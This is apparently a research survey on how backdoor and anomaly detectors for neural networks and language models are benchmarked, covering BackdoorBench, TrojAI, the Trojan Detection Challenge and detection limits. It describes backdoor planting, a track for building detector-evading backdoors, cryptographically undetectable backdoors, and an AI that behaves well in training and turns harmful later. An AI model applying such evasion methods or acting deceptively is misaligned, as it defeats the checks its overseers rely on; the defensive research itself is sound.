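The last two columns are averages over attacks at a poisoning rate of 5%. The new method beats the best earlier method on each of the four datasets, but its lead on CIFAR-10 is only 0.007. Two of the earlier methods averaged 0.593 and 0.514 on Tiny ImageNet, so by this measure they did worse than rejecting every image. A DER of 0.7 is therefore poor on Tiny ImageNet but moderate on CIFAR-10, so an average over datasets combines scores that are not directly comparable.

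Keenan and colleagues used the test labels to choose the threshold with the highest DER for each detector. This gave all the detectors, including run-time ones such as STRIP, an advantage over repair methods, which have no such threshold to choose. The comparison between detectors is therefore fairer than the comparison between detectors and repair methods.

The conversion can also hide what a method did. Neural Cleanse first tests whether a model has a backdoor and then tries to remove it. It scored exactly 0.500 against five of the seven attacks on CIFAR-10, probably because it classified those models as clean and left them unchanged, which would be five missed detections. But the DER doesn't include that classification or measure how often Neural Cleanse would raise a false alarm on a clean model.

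Keenan and colleagues also found quality problems in some of the BackdoorBench data and left out the affected combinations of attack and dataset. Their overall average covers 25 of the 28 possible combinations of seven attacks and four datasets. They report another problem with Tiny ImageNet at a poisoning rate of 1%. Earlier users of the same files may have unknowingly included the faulty cases in their averages.

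### What other frameworks hold fixed

Frameworks differ in how much of the comparison they fix in advance. TrojanZoo, the framework closest to BackdoorBench, had 8 attacks and 14 defences when Wu and colleagues compared the two. In TrojanZoo each module is a class, so a new method can inherit code from an existing one, while BackdoorBench builds each method as a sequence of functions. This affects how easy the code is to extend, but two researchers using the same framework could still choose different datasets, poisoning rates and training settings.

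BackdoorMBTI covers images, text and audio, and its stages can exchange saved files. The example in its *Getting Started* guide loads a poisoned training set, a poisoned test set and a backdoored ResNet-18 from disk before it sets up the defence. Researchers who share those three files can test their detectors on the same model instead of each training a new one. The example also includes the whole clean CIFAR-10 training set in the settings it passes along, so a defence that is supposed to work with a few clean images could presumably read all 50,000.

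OpenOOD, which Yang, Wang and colleagues released in 2022, tests whether detectors can recognise images unlike a classifier's training data. It provides fixed datasets, trained checkpoints and metrics, so for many methods the only new code is the function that calculates a score. These shared components make results easy to compare, but they also mean that many papers depend on the same few networks.

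BackdoorLLM (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) mainly standardises attacks on language models. It provides data and code for planting backdoors through poisoned examples, edited weights or altered activations. A detector's developer would still have to choose trusted data, clean control models and a detection metric.

Researchers still use BackdoorBench, as the 2026 papers by Keenan and colleagues and by Yu, Fang and colleagues show. That doesn't prove anyone maintains it, because researchers can keep downloading files that nobody is correcting.

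### Attackers and defenders who could not meet

An interface lets an attack and a defence run together even if their threat models, meaning their assumptions about what the attacker and the defender can each do, are incompatible. Two of the original BackdoorBench attacks, WaNet and Input-aware, assume that the attacker controls the training process, while two of the defences, ABL and DBD, work by changing how the defender trains the model. These assumptions conflict because only one side can control training.

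The 2022 grid nevertheless includes all four pairings, which account for 400 of the 8,000 evaluations. A toolkit can produce a number for them, for example by letting the defender train on the attacker's poisoned data, but the attacker then lacks the control that the attack assumes. Leaving these cells empty or reporting them separately would be better.

The same difficulty affects detectors borrowed from research with other aims. Jenner et al. give the example of fine-tuning a model on trusted data, which is a decent defence against backdoors. But they are ultimately concerned with an AI system that behaves well throughout training and turns harmful once it can succeed. The trusted data is then just the normal training data, so further training on it would probably not help. A high score on a backdoor task would be misleading evidence about such a method.

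### Detectors that need more than the interface provides

The simplest interface gives a detector the model and some trusted inputs, but many of the detectors Johnston and colleagues tried also need something else.

| Detector | What it needs besides the model and trusted inputs |
|---|---|
| Attribution | the two answers to compare, such as "yes" and "no" |
| Sparse autoencoder | an autoencoder already trained on the base model |
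| Misconception probe | a labelled set of misconceptions and correct statements |
| Prompt rephrasing | text that it can rewrite |
| Quantum entropy | the unlabelled test batch |

Keenan et al.'s method must alter the model's weights and compute gradients many times, so access to activations alone would not be enough. Real applications may also provide other information. Jenner et al. mention failed tampering attempts, a few known anomalies, and artificial examples of anomalies. An interface that only separates inputs into trusted and untrusted cannot represent this information.

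Developers can add optional inputs, but then some detectors will run on only some tasks. Suppose a framework has 12 detectors and 10 tasks, four detectors work only on text, and five tasks use images. Of the 120 possible results, 20 will be missing. If the text detectors' averages cover only the five text tasks, comparing them with averages over all ten could produce a false ranking. The framework therefore has to report which tasks each average includes.

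Optional inputs also weaken the guarantee that all detectors received the same information. One solution is for each detector to declare which inputs it uses and for the framework to pass it only those. The framework can then automatically group detectors in the results table by the inputs they received.

### Reimplemented methods and drifting versions

A framework's version of a published method may differ from the original because developers have to rewrite the method to fit the interface, and papers often leave out details that affect the result. Wu and colleagues excluded methods with many steps and settings because they were too hard to reproduce. This makes the remaining results more reliable, but it favours simple methods, and a complicated detector may be missing even if it works well.

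When a method does badly in a framework, readers need to know whether its code is right. In the comparison by Keenan and colleagues, ABL had a DER score of 0.916 against one attack on CIFAR-10 and 0.124 against another. The lower score means that clean accuracy fell by at least 75 percentage points. ABL may be that unstable, or its settings or code may have been wrong for that attack. Before running a full grid, developers can check each method by reproducing at least one published result on the original model and data. If they can't reproduce one, they should say so beside the method's scores.

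Results for the same named detector and model can also differ, as EleutherAI's two different averages for Mahalanobis distance on Mistral showed. To make a result traceable, researchers can publish the exact version of the code, a hash of each model and data file (a short code calculated from the file's contents that identifies it), and the score for every input. Anyone can then recalculate the AUROC from those scores without running the model. Researchers can also regularly run a simple detector on one fixed task. If the detector's score changes after an update or differs between two forks, the versions no longer give comparable results.

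Even well-maintained frameworks usually publish their test labels with the tasks, so developers can tune their detectors on those labels. Jenner and his co-authors warn of a significant risk that researchers will optimise for imperfect benchmarks instead of the real problem. Preventing repeated tuning on the test set requires an organiser to keep the test data private and run the detectors.

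## Hidden-test competitions and what they found

Developers can overfit a detector to a public task suite, even without intending to, so its published score may not show how well it would work on other models. Competitions limit this by withholding the test labels, and sometimes the test models, from developers.

TrojAI was a large competition of this kind. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started it in 2020, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests. According to the project's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), TrojAI focused on one situation, in which an organisation obtains a finished model from someone else, can't inspect the training data, and wants to check the model before using it.

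### How TrojAI ran a round

Each detection round followed roughly the same steps:

1. The evaluators trained a population of models for one task, such as classifying images, and planted backdoors in about half of them.
2. They divided the population into three sets. They published the training set with its labels and withheld the test and holdout sets.
3. Each team packed its detector into a container, a single file that holds a program and all the software it needs, and uploaded it.
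4. NIST's server first tried the container on a few public models to catch software errors.
5. The server then ran it on every test model, on a virtual machine with no network connection. For each model, the detector returned a probability that it had a backdoor.
6. The server put the score on a public leaderboard and sent the team its logs. A team could submit again after about 12 hours.
7. The evaluators ran selected detectors on the holdout set, to see whether teams had fitted their detectors to the test set.
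8. The next round changed the design, for example by using a new task or type of trigger.

NIST decided not to send the test models to the teams and ask for predictions, because people could then have examined the models by hand and the aim was automatic detection. Sending them would have been much easier for researchers whose code needs supervision. For official results, a container also had to be able to retrain its detector on a new population of similar models, so that it would remain useful after the round.

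The evaluators produced 19,264 models in all, from tiny networks to language models with up to 9 billion parameters. The table shows how the sets changed in some of the rounds.

| Round | Public training models | Test models | Holdout models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 1,007 | 288 | 288 |
| Sentiment classification, April 2021 | 48 | 480 | 480 |
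| PDF malware detection, December 2022 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 12 | 12 | none |
| Language models, October 2024 | 11 | 136 | none |

The evaluators deliberately reduced the training sets, because a real user is unlikely to have a thousand labelled examples. The small test sets are harder to justify. If half of the 12 language models in the April 2024 round had backdoors, the AUROC of a detector that guessed at random would average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.17, so it could easily score 0.7 by luck.

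### What the scores can leak

Hidden labels can still leak through the leaderboard. Suppose that it reports accuracy on N models, half of them with backdoors. A team submits k sets of random guesses, reverses every set that scored below 50%, and takes a majority vote for each model. The vote is right with a probability of about

Φ(0.8 √(k/N))

where Φ(x) is again the share of a standard bell curve below x. One submission every 12 hours allows 120 in two months. With 288 test models, the vote would be right about 70% of the time, although none of the guesses had anything to do with backdoors. To do this in TrojAI, a container would have to give each model the same guess every time it saw it, for example by calculating the guess from the weights.

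There is no sign that any team tried this, but ordinary trial and error leaks information in the same way. Reese and colleagues call it "a sort of manual gradient ascent". Such tuning does not raise scores on the holdout set, so a detector that benefited from it should score noticeably better on the test set.

### Overfitting and over-specialisation

The evaluators looked for such gaps in the image-classification round of February 2021, the fourth numbered round, by comparing the log loss of the teams' detectors on all three sets. The submissions from one team, Perspecta-PurdueRutgers, clearly show overfitting to the public models. Its first submission did badly on every set. The next three did very well on the training set but poorly on the other two. The fifth did worse on the training set but better on both hidden sets, and it beat the round's target. Anyone who had only the public models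 would have preferred one of the earlier versions.

The evaluators found no detector that did significantly better on the test set than on the holdout set, so repeated submissions do not seem to have caused much overfitting. This comparison would easily have revealed the voting trick, but it could have missed an advantage of 0.01 or 0.02 in AUROC. For a detector with a true AUROC of 0.9, the difference between its scores on two sets of 288 models has a standard deviation of about 0.027 from sampling alone.

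Over-specialisation was a bigger problem. The evaluators ran detectors from the second, third and fourth rounds on the models from all three. Although the task was always image classification, detectors often did well only on models from their own round. The ARM-UCSD team's third-round detector, for example, did well on that round's models but poorly on those from the second and fourth. Perspecta-PurdueRutgers improved over time, with some of its fourth-round detectors also doing well on the second round's models and reasonably well on the third's. TrinitySRITrojAI's fourth-round detectors did not transfer to either earlier round.

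These comparisons also used log loss, so part of the failure may come from badly scaled probabilities instead of a bad ranking of the models.

### How the target shaped the submissions

In the early rounds, a team "beat" the round if its average log loss fell below 0.345, half the loss from always predicting 0.5. Teams put a lot of work into adjusting their probabilities. In the twelfth round, one team submitted a detector that output only 0 or 0.92 and had the round's best log loss, 0.147, with an AUROC of 0.958. Another of the team's submissions used a wider range of probabilities and had the best AUROC, 0.992, but its log loss was 0.244. TrojAI later made AUROC its main metric, which would have ranked the second detector above the first.

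The target may also have affected how hard teams tried. In each round from the first to the tenth, the best log loss was between 0.247 and 0.324, never far below the target. Reese and colleagues observed that once teams had beaten the target in a round, they often turned to experimental methods that did worse. The leaderboard therefore shows which methods passed, but not necessarily the best scores their developers could have reached.

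Researchers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory took the best submitted detector from each team and trained a model to combine their scores. The combination had a lower log loss than the best single detector in 10 of 11 rounds, averaging 0.20 compared with 0.28. But the researchers fitted the combination to labelled test models, using four-fifths of them to predict the remaining fifth, whereas the single detectors were built without those labels. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better-calibrated probabilities rather than from different detectors catching different backdoors.

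### Sensitivity to the detector's settings

NIST also tested how much a good detector depends on its settings. It used ICSI-2, which calculates statistics from a model's weights and classifies them with many small decision trees. ICSI-2 had an AUROC of 0.987 when it was third on the leaderboard. NIST varied one training setting at a time across 128 values within the developers' recommended range, and retrained the detector for each value. It then ran every version on 119 models, which gave 15,232 verdicts per setting.

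| Setting varied | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|
| Number of features considered | 20.6% |
| Learning rate | 10.2% |
| Number of trees | 6.0% |
| Maximum depth of a tree | 5.4% |
| Minimum examples needed to split a branch | 1.4% |
| Minimum examples at the end of a branch | 1.0% |

Anyone retraining ICSI-2 for a new kind of model therefore has to choose two of the settings carefully, because a bad choice could make one of the round's best detectors mediocre. For most settings, the values that led to wrong verdicts were not clearly separate from those that led to right ones, so a user could not avoid errors by staying out of a particular range.

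A second detector, from Perspecta-PurdueRutgers, shows the opposite pattern for a setting called the noise scale. It made 1,024 errors, exactly 8 × 128. The most likely explanation is that it misclassified the same eight models at each of the 128 values, in which case the setting would have made no difference.

The final report assigns this experiment to the object-detection round of August 2022, probably by mistake. That round had 144 test models, while the PDF malware round had 120, and the attack names in the results match those used for PDF files. The sensitivity figures therefore probably describe the very small networks of the PDF malware round, and larger networks might give different results.

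### Sensitivity to the model

The evaluators also searched for properties of the models that made detection harder. They represented each good detector by a decision tree that predicts, from a model's properties, whether the detector will classify it correctly. Across rounds, the number of passes through the training data, the batch size and the learning rate all significantly affected detection. This agrees with what Yan and colleagues found when they varied training intensity in language models. Detectors were also less accurate on models with few classes.

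In one round, the models steered a simulated vehicle towards a target and around an obstacle, and the trigger was a particular movement by other objects nearby. Eight detectors judged 80 models. Their verdicts were correct about 94.7% of the time for the shallower networks and 84.4% for the deeper ones, with published margins of error of 2.5 and 4.0 points. The calculation of these margins assumes that the 640 verdicts are independent, but each model received eight of them. If all eight detectors tended to fail on the same models, the margins would be closer to 7 and 11 points, and the difference between shallower and deeper networks could be due to chance.

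The evaluators may have influenced the results by accident. They trained some models on adversarial images to make the models more robust. A later analysis of the fourth and sixth rounds linked the settings of this training to how confidently the best detector flagged backdoored models. In the fourth round, models with two triggers also seemed easier to catch than models with one. A detector's score in such a round depends partly on how many models of each kind the evaluators made.

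### Which methods did best

Two main strategies emerged, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistics in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast, and Reese and colleagues conclude that it worked best on smaller models for which the detector had a reference set of clean and backdoored examples. On large models, the traces of a backdoor became too faint. Trigger inversion searches for an input change that sets off the backdoor. It needs far more computing time but was "arguably the most successful approach" in the rounds, especially as the models grew.

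These conclusions depend on how the evaluators made the models. Where possible, they trained each network from scratch with a new random seed, because this gave a more varied and difficult set of models. It also made weight analysis harder, since that method works better when all the models are fine-tuned from one known original. Weight analysis might have done best in a competition that used only fine-tuned models. But the language-model rounds did use fine-tuning, and weight analysis did not solve them, so model size probably matters too.

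Techniques often failed to carry over from one domain to another. A trigger search for images can use gradients to make small changes to individual pixels. Text consists of discrete tokens, which can't be changed by small amounts, so the same search needs major changes to work on text. Teams could often keep their general approach, but adapting it to each new domain took a lot of work.

Detectors did poorly on language models. In the October 2024 round, submitted detectors had AUROCs below 0.6 and log losses above 1.0, while always answering 0.5 would give a log loss of 0.69. If half of the 136 test models had backdoors, a useless detector's AUROC would have a standard deviation of 0.05, so even the best submissions were hard to distinguish from guessing. Reese and colleagues call traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models. Their results support this claim for the detectors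 submitted in 2024, but are weaker evidence about methods nobody had built yet.

### When an untampered model has a trigger

A detector may find a working trigger in a model that nobody tampered with. For example, a classifier that has seen cows mostly on grass may label anything on a green background as a cow. An attacker could exploit this weakness much like a planted backdoor. Reese and colleagues call such a weakness a natural trojan and report that false positives were a major problem throughout TrojAI. Teams had to write filters to remove them.

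Whether flagging such a model is a false alarm depends on what the user wants to know. The flag is an error for someone investigating a supplier, who wants to know whether anyone tampered with the model. But it is correct for someone deciding whether to install the model in a car, who wants to know whether a small change to an input can control its output.

The choice can greatly change the measured error rates. Suppose a test has 100 backdoored models and 100 untampered ones, and a detector flags 95 of the backdoored models and 20 of the untampered ones. The evaluators then check those 20 and find that 15 have a natural trigger as effective as a planted one. Later they search the 80 untampered models that the detector passed and find 15 more with such a trigger.

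| What counts as positive | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Someone planted a backdoor | 95% | 20% |
| A working trigger exists, checking only flagged models | 96% | 6% |
| A working trigger exists, checking every model | 85% | 7% |

Checking only the flagged models credits the detector for the natural triggers it found and ignores the ones it missed, though it takes less work. To count these weaknesses, evaluators have to search every clean model, preferably with a different method from the detectors under test.

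They also need a limit on what counts as a trigger. Popovic and colleagues ran into this problem with their DeBackdoor method, which searches for triggers using only a model's outputs. On 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, it looked for patches of up to 10 × 10 pixels. A patch that large can redraw the digit, so it can succeed on almost every image even in a clean model. Many of the patches found in clean models were in the middle of the image, where the digit is. When DeBackdoor named the wrong target label for a backdoored digit classifier, it always named 8, apparently because other digits are easy to turn into an 8.

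Popovic and colleagues argue that any trigger with a high success rate is a vulnerability, whether it was planted or arose naturally. Yet their AUROC, like nearly all published scores, treats flagging a clean model for a natural trigger as a mistake. It would be fairer to fix the trigger's maximum size and minimum success rate in advance, then report error rates both with and without natural triggers counted as vulnerabilities.

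TrojAI's evaluators tried to avoid the problem by making their models accurate and resistant to adversarial images, and by leaving out those that missed their accuracy requirements. This made the labels more reliable, but the measured false-positive rates are probably lower than they would be in ordinary use, because models that users download may not have been trained or screened this way.

### The Trojan Detection Challenge

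A second competition, held in 2022, hid the answers differently. Participants downloaded the test networks and submitted predictions, while the organizers kept only the labels secret (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023, *The Trojan Detection Challenge*).

| | TrojAI | Trojan Detection Challenge 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| What teams submitted | a program | predictions |
| Who could inspect the test models | the evaluators | everyone |
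| Submission limit | about one every 12 hours | five a day in validation, five in total on the test set |
| Protection against fitting to the scores | a second withheld set | a separate test phase |

The validation phase of the detection track opened on 19 July, and the test phase on 17 October. The organisers explained on the Trojan Detection Challenge competition page that the validation leaderboard was for developing detectors and did not decide the ranking. The validation and test sets had 1,000 networks each. The voting trick could have reached about 70% accuracy on the validation set, by the formula above, with 450 submissions over those 90 days. With the five submissions allowed on the test set, it would have reached only 52%. The limit works only if each team has one account, so the organisers threatened in the *FAQ* to disqualify anyone who opened more.

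The networks classified images from four standard datasets, and half of them had backdoors, triggered by either a patch or a faint pattern across the whole image. To make the backdoors hard to detect, the organisers fine-tuned clean networks to respond to the trigger and penalised them during training for becoming too different from clean ones. Participants got 1,000 labelled networks for training but were not allowed to train more backdoored networks, because that would have favoured teams with more computing power. The organisers trusted participants to follow this rule and checked the winners' code.

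In all, 70 teams made 1,210 submissions across the tracks. The table compares the winners with the best baseline in each track.

| Track | Measure | Winner | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect backdoored networks | AUROC | 0.9998 | 0.737 |
| Name the attacker's target label | accuracy | 98.6% | 55.7% |
| Locate the trigger patch | overlap with the true patch | 28.4% | 6.6% |
| Detect another team's evasive backdoors | AUROC | 1.000 | 0.603 |

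The overlap is the area shared by the predicted and true patches, divided by the total area they cover. It is the only measure here on which the winners were far from perfect.

The detection winner, a team called Exness, simply trained a standard statistical model on summary statistics of each layer's weights. Part of the gap between its score of 0.9998 and the 0.737 of the best baseline, Neural Cleanse, comes from Exness having more information, since its model learned from labelled networks and Neural Cleanse doesn't. The result fits TrojAI's finding that weight analysis does well on small models when a reference set is available.

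The near-perfect score may also reflect how the organisers made the networks. Their paper describes the extra fine-tuning only for the backdoored ones. If the clean networks had no comparable fine-tuning, a weight-based detector could have succeeded by detecting the fine-tuning instead of the backdoor.

In another track, participants instead built backdoored networks, which the organisers tested against three detectors. Each entry's score was the highest AUROC any detector achieved, so lower was better. The winner scored 0.493, compared with 0.739 for the organisers' own evasive backdoors. Mazeika and colleagues later found that this metric rewarded participants for pushing two of the detectors below 0.5, even though a detector with an AUROC of 0.3 is useful, since reversing its scores gives 0.7. Replacing each AUROC A with the larger of A and 1 − A would have removed the incentive. The winning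 entries still beat the organisers' backdoors after a correction for this.

In the final round, the organisers used one of the three best evasion methods to make 1,000 new networks. Their baseline detectors scored between 0.49 and 0.60 on these, but two teams reached 1.000. A backdoor that evades every existing detector may therefore be easy for a new one to find. However, the defenders knew they were facing a single attack method on a single kind of network, which they would seldom know in practice. At least one of the two teams trained a classifier directly on the weights, which requires labelled examples.

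The 2023 edition moved to language models and changed the task to recovering backdoor triggers. Participants knew that the models contained many backdoors and received the text each backdoor was meant to produce. Because every model had backdoors, the results don't measure how often a detector would flag a clean one, and they aren't comparable with the AUROCs from 2022.

### A finished competition as a fixed benchmark

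The Trojan Detection Challenge (2022) organisers put the test networks online for anyone to download and later released the validation labels on the competition's website. Researchers who didn't take part can now compare new detectors with the competition's entries.

In 2025, Popovic and colleagues reported that DeBackdoor outperformed "all of the 39 submissions" in detection, in identifying the target label and in locating the trigger. The 39 are probably the entries on the final leaderboards, because the organisers counted far more submissions.

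The claim about detection is hard to reconcile with the paper's other results. DeBackdoor had a perfect AUROC on seven of the eight combinations of dataset and trigger type, but only 0.9 for patches on handwritten digits. Networks with that backdoor are one-eighth of the backdoored networks, and clean digit networks are one-quarter of the clean ones, so these two groups form 1/32 of all pairs of a backdoored and a clean network. Misranking a tenth of those pairs lowers the overall AUROC by about 0.003. Even if DeBackdoor ranked every other pair correctly, its AUROC on the whole set would be at most 0.997, below the winner's 0.9998.

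A score of 0.997 would still be impressive, because DeBackdoor had neither labelled networks nor access to the weights, while the winner had both. But Popovic and colleagues had advantages that the 2022 entrants lacked. They could run their method as often as they liked, and they chose settings such as the number of search steps by testing them on part of the competition's data. They also scored patch and whole-image triggers separately, whereas the entrants had to give each network one score without knowing which kind of trigger it might have.

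DeBackdoor has many authors at the Qatar Computing Research Institute, and a team called QCRI came second in the 2022 detection track with an AUROC of 0.9996. If some of the same people worked on both, they already knew this dataset well when they built DeBackdoor.

The detection track also has little room left for improvement. Its 500 clean and 500 backdoored networks form 250,000 pairs of one clean and one backdoored network, and the gap between first and second place is about 50 pairs. Researchers can still use the dataset to show that a new detector reaches a high score with less information, or to test whether it can locate triggers. They would need new models that neither team has seen to find out which of two good detectors is better.

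## The argument for common benchmarks, premise by premise

New test models take a great deal of computing time, and a shared task suite also needs people to design it and keep it working. The argument for paying these costs has four premises:

1. Scores that detectors earned in different setups cannot be ranked against each other.
2. If every detector runs on one shared suite, their scores can be ranked.
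3. A detector that ranks higher on the suite will usually do better in use.
4. The value of such rankings outweighs the cost of the suite and any narrowing of research.

If all four premises are true, researchers should build common benchmark suites and report results on them. The premises about use and resources matter as much as the other two, because a ranking that predicts nothing isn't worth producing.

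### Premise 1: different setups

Wu and colleagues, who built BackdoorBench, describe backdoor research as a rapid arms race in which each new attack or defence relies on an assumption that a later one soon breaks. When a new method is tested narrowly, readers can't tell whether its assumption holds, so the number of new methods is a poor measure of progress. Experiments by Abad and colleagues support this view, since the ranking of PDB and I-BAU on CIFAR-100 reversed between two poisoning rates.

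Two detectors from different papers can be ranked indirectly through a shared baseline only if each detector's lead over that baseline is about the same in every setup. For example, if detector A beats Mahalanobis distance by 0.10 in one paper and detector B beats it by 0.03 in another, A seems better by 0.07. The gap between PDB and I-BAU changed by about 15 points, so such leads can be very unstable. Indirect ranking also needs a common baseline, and Abad and colleagues cite four papers that did not compare their defence with any other.

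The premise holds for the small differences that often separate leading methods, but it is too strong as an absolute rule. If one method fails in nearly every published setup and another works in most, the second is probably better.

### Premise 2: one shared suite

Jenner and his co-authors support this premise by comparing anomaly detection with interpretability, which tries to explain a network's workings in terms people understand. Interpretability is hard to benchmark because someone has to judge the explanation, whereas an anomaly detector only has to produce scores, which an evaluator can check against labels. They add that such concrete benchmarks have been extremely useful in machine learning.

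But many backdoor researchers already use CIFAR-10, BadNets and some version of ResNet by habit, and the results are not encouraging. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that CIFAR-10's popularity makes studies easier to compare, but worry that researchers have fitted their defences to this setup, for instance by exploiting a feature of ResNets that other networks lack.

BackdoorBench shows how little researchers can learn from such a habit. In its results for one ResNet at 5% poisoning, most defences did well against BadNets, so that attack hardly separates them. Blended, an equally old attack, still defeated many of them on all four datasets. Most defences also did much worse on Tiny ImageNet than on the three smaller datasets.

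This is weaker evidence against the premise than it first seems. Papers that share a dataset and an attack still differ in other settings, so their results are only roughly comparable. Narrow results can also be ranked perfectly well, but the ranking may not hold elsewhere, which is an objection to the claim about use.

The deliberate variety that Abad and colleagues recommend would give broader results but would make an overall ranking harder. Different detectors may do best on different tasks, as Roger and colleagues found with measurement tampering. Researchers can still use the suite to rank detectors on each task, but combining the tasks requires weights, and the right weights depend on what the user wants to detect.

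Even a planned suite can have gaps. The 2024 BackdoorBench study crossed 12 attacks with 16 defences, at 5 poisoning rates, on 4 datasets and 4 networks. That makes 15,360 combinations, but the paper reports 11,492. Some of the missing quarter are probably impossible, as in the 2022 grid. But unless two defences are missing the same combinations, their averages cover different tasks.

### Premise 3: from the suite to real use

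This premise is a claim about a correlation. Let r be the correlation, across detectors, between the score on the suite and performance in use. If both follow bell curves, the detector with the higher suite score is also the better one in use with probability

½ + arcsin(r) / π

where the arcsine is in radians. When r is 0, this is 50%, a coin toss. It rises to 67% when r is 0.5 and 80% when r is 0.8. None of the studies described so far measured r, because that would take a collection of real anomalies with reliable labels. TrojAI suggests that it can be low even between similar test sets, since many detectors did well only on models from their own round.

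#### Planted anomalies as stand-ins

The main worry, which Jenner and his co-authors raise themselves, is that every benchmark with known answers might be a bad proxy for realistic cases, and that it might be hard to find out whether it is. In most backdoor tasks, someone has trained the model to misbehave on particular inputs, whereas the AI system that concerns them most would become harmful without such training.

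Planting an anomaly can also make it too easy to find, because narrow fine-tuning leaves traces in a model's activations (*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, 2025). *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes ways to measure this problem in model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a fault in order to study it. One test trains a classifier to tell the organism's written reasoning from the original model's. If the organism is perfectly natural, the classifier is right only 50% of the time. Another test checks for relevant tokens in the difference between the two models' activations, and a natural organism should show none. Both tests assume that a realistic faulty model would mostly behave and process text like the original. That seems reasonable for a rare backdoor but less so for a fault that affects everything the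 model does.

Researchers can also look for faults that nobody planted. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) reports one in OLMo 2 7B, an open language model, using a test of 120 prompts. After a standard stage of training on preferred and rejected answers, the model complied with harmful requests far more often if the user added a harmless formatting instruction. Before that stage, it almost never complied, with or without the instruction. The fault has a trigger much like a backdoor's, but it came from automatically generated training data that nobody had poisoned. It would be a valuable addition to a benchmark suite, although one fault in one model isn't enough to tell whether detectors rank in the same order on planted and unplanted anomalies.

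For some anomalies, even finding reliable examples is difficult. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers currently lack examples of AI behavior that they can confidently label as strategically deceptive or honest, and that the proposed workarounds are useful but insufficient on their own. Evaluators can plant an anomaly to make its label more certain, but this makes the case less realistic.

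Testing a detector on anomalies of different origins reduces the risk that it depends on traces of fine-tuning. Keenan and colleagues report preliminary results for their method on backdoors, adversarial images, and images unlike the training data. The last two aren't created by fine-tuning the model, so a method that works on all three probably doesn't depend on such traces.

#### What counts as an anomalous mechanism

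Because "anomalous mechanism" has no agreed definition, whoever builds a benchmark suite must decide which inputs count as anomalous. Jenner and his co-authors admit that these decisions rest on intuition, and they hope a standard collection of example problems will help. Such a collection would partly define what counts as anomalous, as well as measure how well detectors find it.

A proposal in the comments on their post shows the difficulty. A reader suggested adding optimised text to a prompt so that a language model answers "170" to any sum. Its answers would then seem to have an unusual cause. Someone replied that when the right answer is 170, it is hard to know how much the unusual mechanism contributes. Wrong answers are clearer cases, but they may also be much easier to detect.

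In a separate note on obstacles to benchmarks, Jenner considers tests in which people are part of the detector. If an AI system proposed a very important plan, a whole team might spend many hours checking it for tampering, so a benchmark suite should perhaps allow human checking too. On simple backdoor tasks, however, people could just look at the output and see, for example, that a stop sign had been labelled as a speed-limit sign.

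The note considers several ways round this:

- Require detectors to be cheap, which in practice excludes people. This suits a system that checks every input to a busy model, but not one that examines a few crucial decisions.
- Hide the oddity, either by making the backdoor change the output probabilities only slightly or by testing only inputs on which the backdoor's answer happens to be correct. Jenner thinks this is unfair, because the right explanation of the model's normal behaviour would still account for these outputs fairly well.
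- Use narrow subjects in which AI systems outperform people, so that the answer doesn't give the anomaly away. Combining this with the other requirements of a good task may be tricky.

He suggests that it may be better for now to allow only automated detectors, perhaps with a labelled validation set on which researchers can experiment by hand.

Jenner's objection to hidden oddities conflicts with how the quirky-model suite labels prompts. The suite counts Bob's prompts as anomalous even when Alice and Bob would give the same answer. By Jenner's standard, a detector that doesn't flag such a prompt may have done nothing wrong, but its AUROC still falls. The two sides want the detector to find different things, so better code or more data cannot settle the disagreement.

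#### Optimising for the benchmark

Jenner et al. warn that once a suite becomes the usual test, researchers may optimise for it at the expense of the real problem. Hidden labels make it harder to fit a detector to particular test cases, but a whole field can still specialise in the kind of anomaly the organisers chose.

Suppose a suite score is the sum of two unrelated parts. One is the detector's skill in use, with a standard deviation of 1 across detectors. The other comes from peculiarities of the suite and has a standard deviation of 0.75. Then r, the correlation between score and skill, is 1/√(1 + 0.75²), or 0.8. If years of tuning double the second standard deviation to 1.5, r falls to 0.55, and the chance that the higher-scoring of two detectors is really better falls from 80% to 69%. Average scores may rise throughout, so the leaderboard would seem to show progress.

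Jenner and his co-authors reply that researchers can use many benchmarks, each isolating a different difficulty, and look for methods that do well on all of them. In the example, averaging four suites with independent peculiarities halves the unwanted standard deviation and brings r back to 0.8. But averaging reduces only the effects of peculiarities that the suites don't share. If all four contain anomalies planted by narrow fine-tuning, a detector that responds to traces of that fine-tuning scores higher on all of them. Adding one task whose anomaly arose another way would then help more than adding several similar tasks.

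Their other reply is to make tests deliberately harder than the expected use. Passing such a test is strong evidence that a detector would handle easier cases. Failure is harder to interpret, because the test may be harder than the application requires, or impossible. For measurement tampering, they therefore want difficult tasks that researchers have strong reasons to think are solvable. Even so, results on a fixed suite do not bound a detector's performance against an adaptive attacker. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) concludes that, under very general conditions, no detector can succeed without assumptions about the attack or the data.

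#### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Some backdoors evade every practical detector that judges a whole model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* for two settings that differ in what the detector can access.

If the detector can only query the model, their result covers any classifier. A malicious trainer can add a backdoor such that no efficient algorithm without the secret key can find a single input where the altered model's output differs from the original's. The proof assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. This is a standard assumption in cryptography.

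If the detector can read all the weights and the training data, the result is much narrower, covering two kinds of network with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are random and not trained further. The proofs assume that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems, such as finding short vectors in a lattice. Goldwasser and colleagues call this a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training. They therefore have not proved their broader statement, that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible, for a detector with full access to an ordinary deep network.

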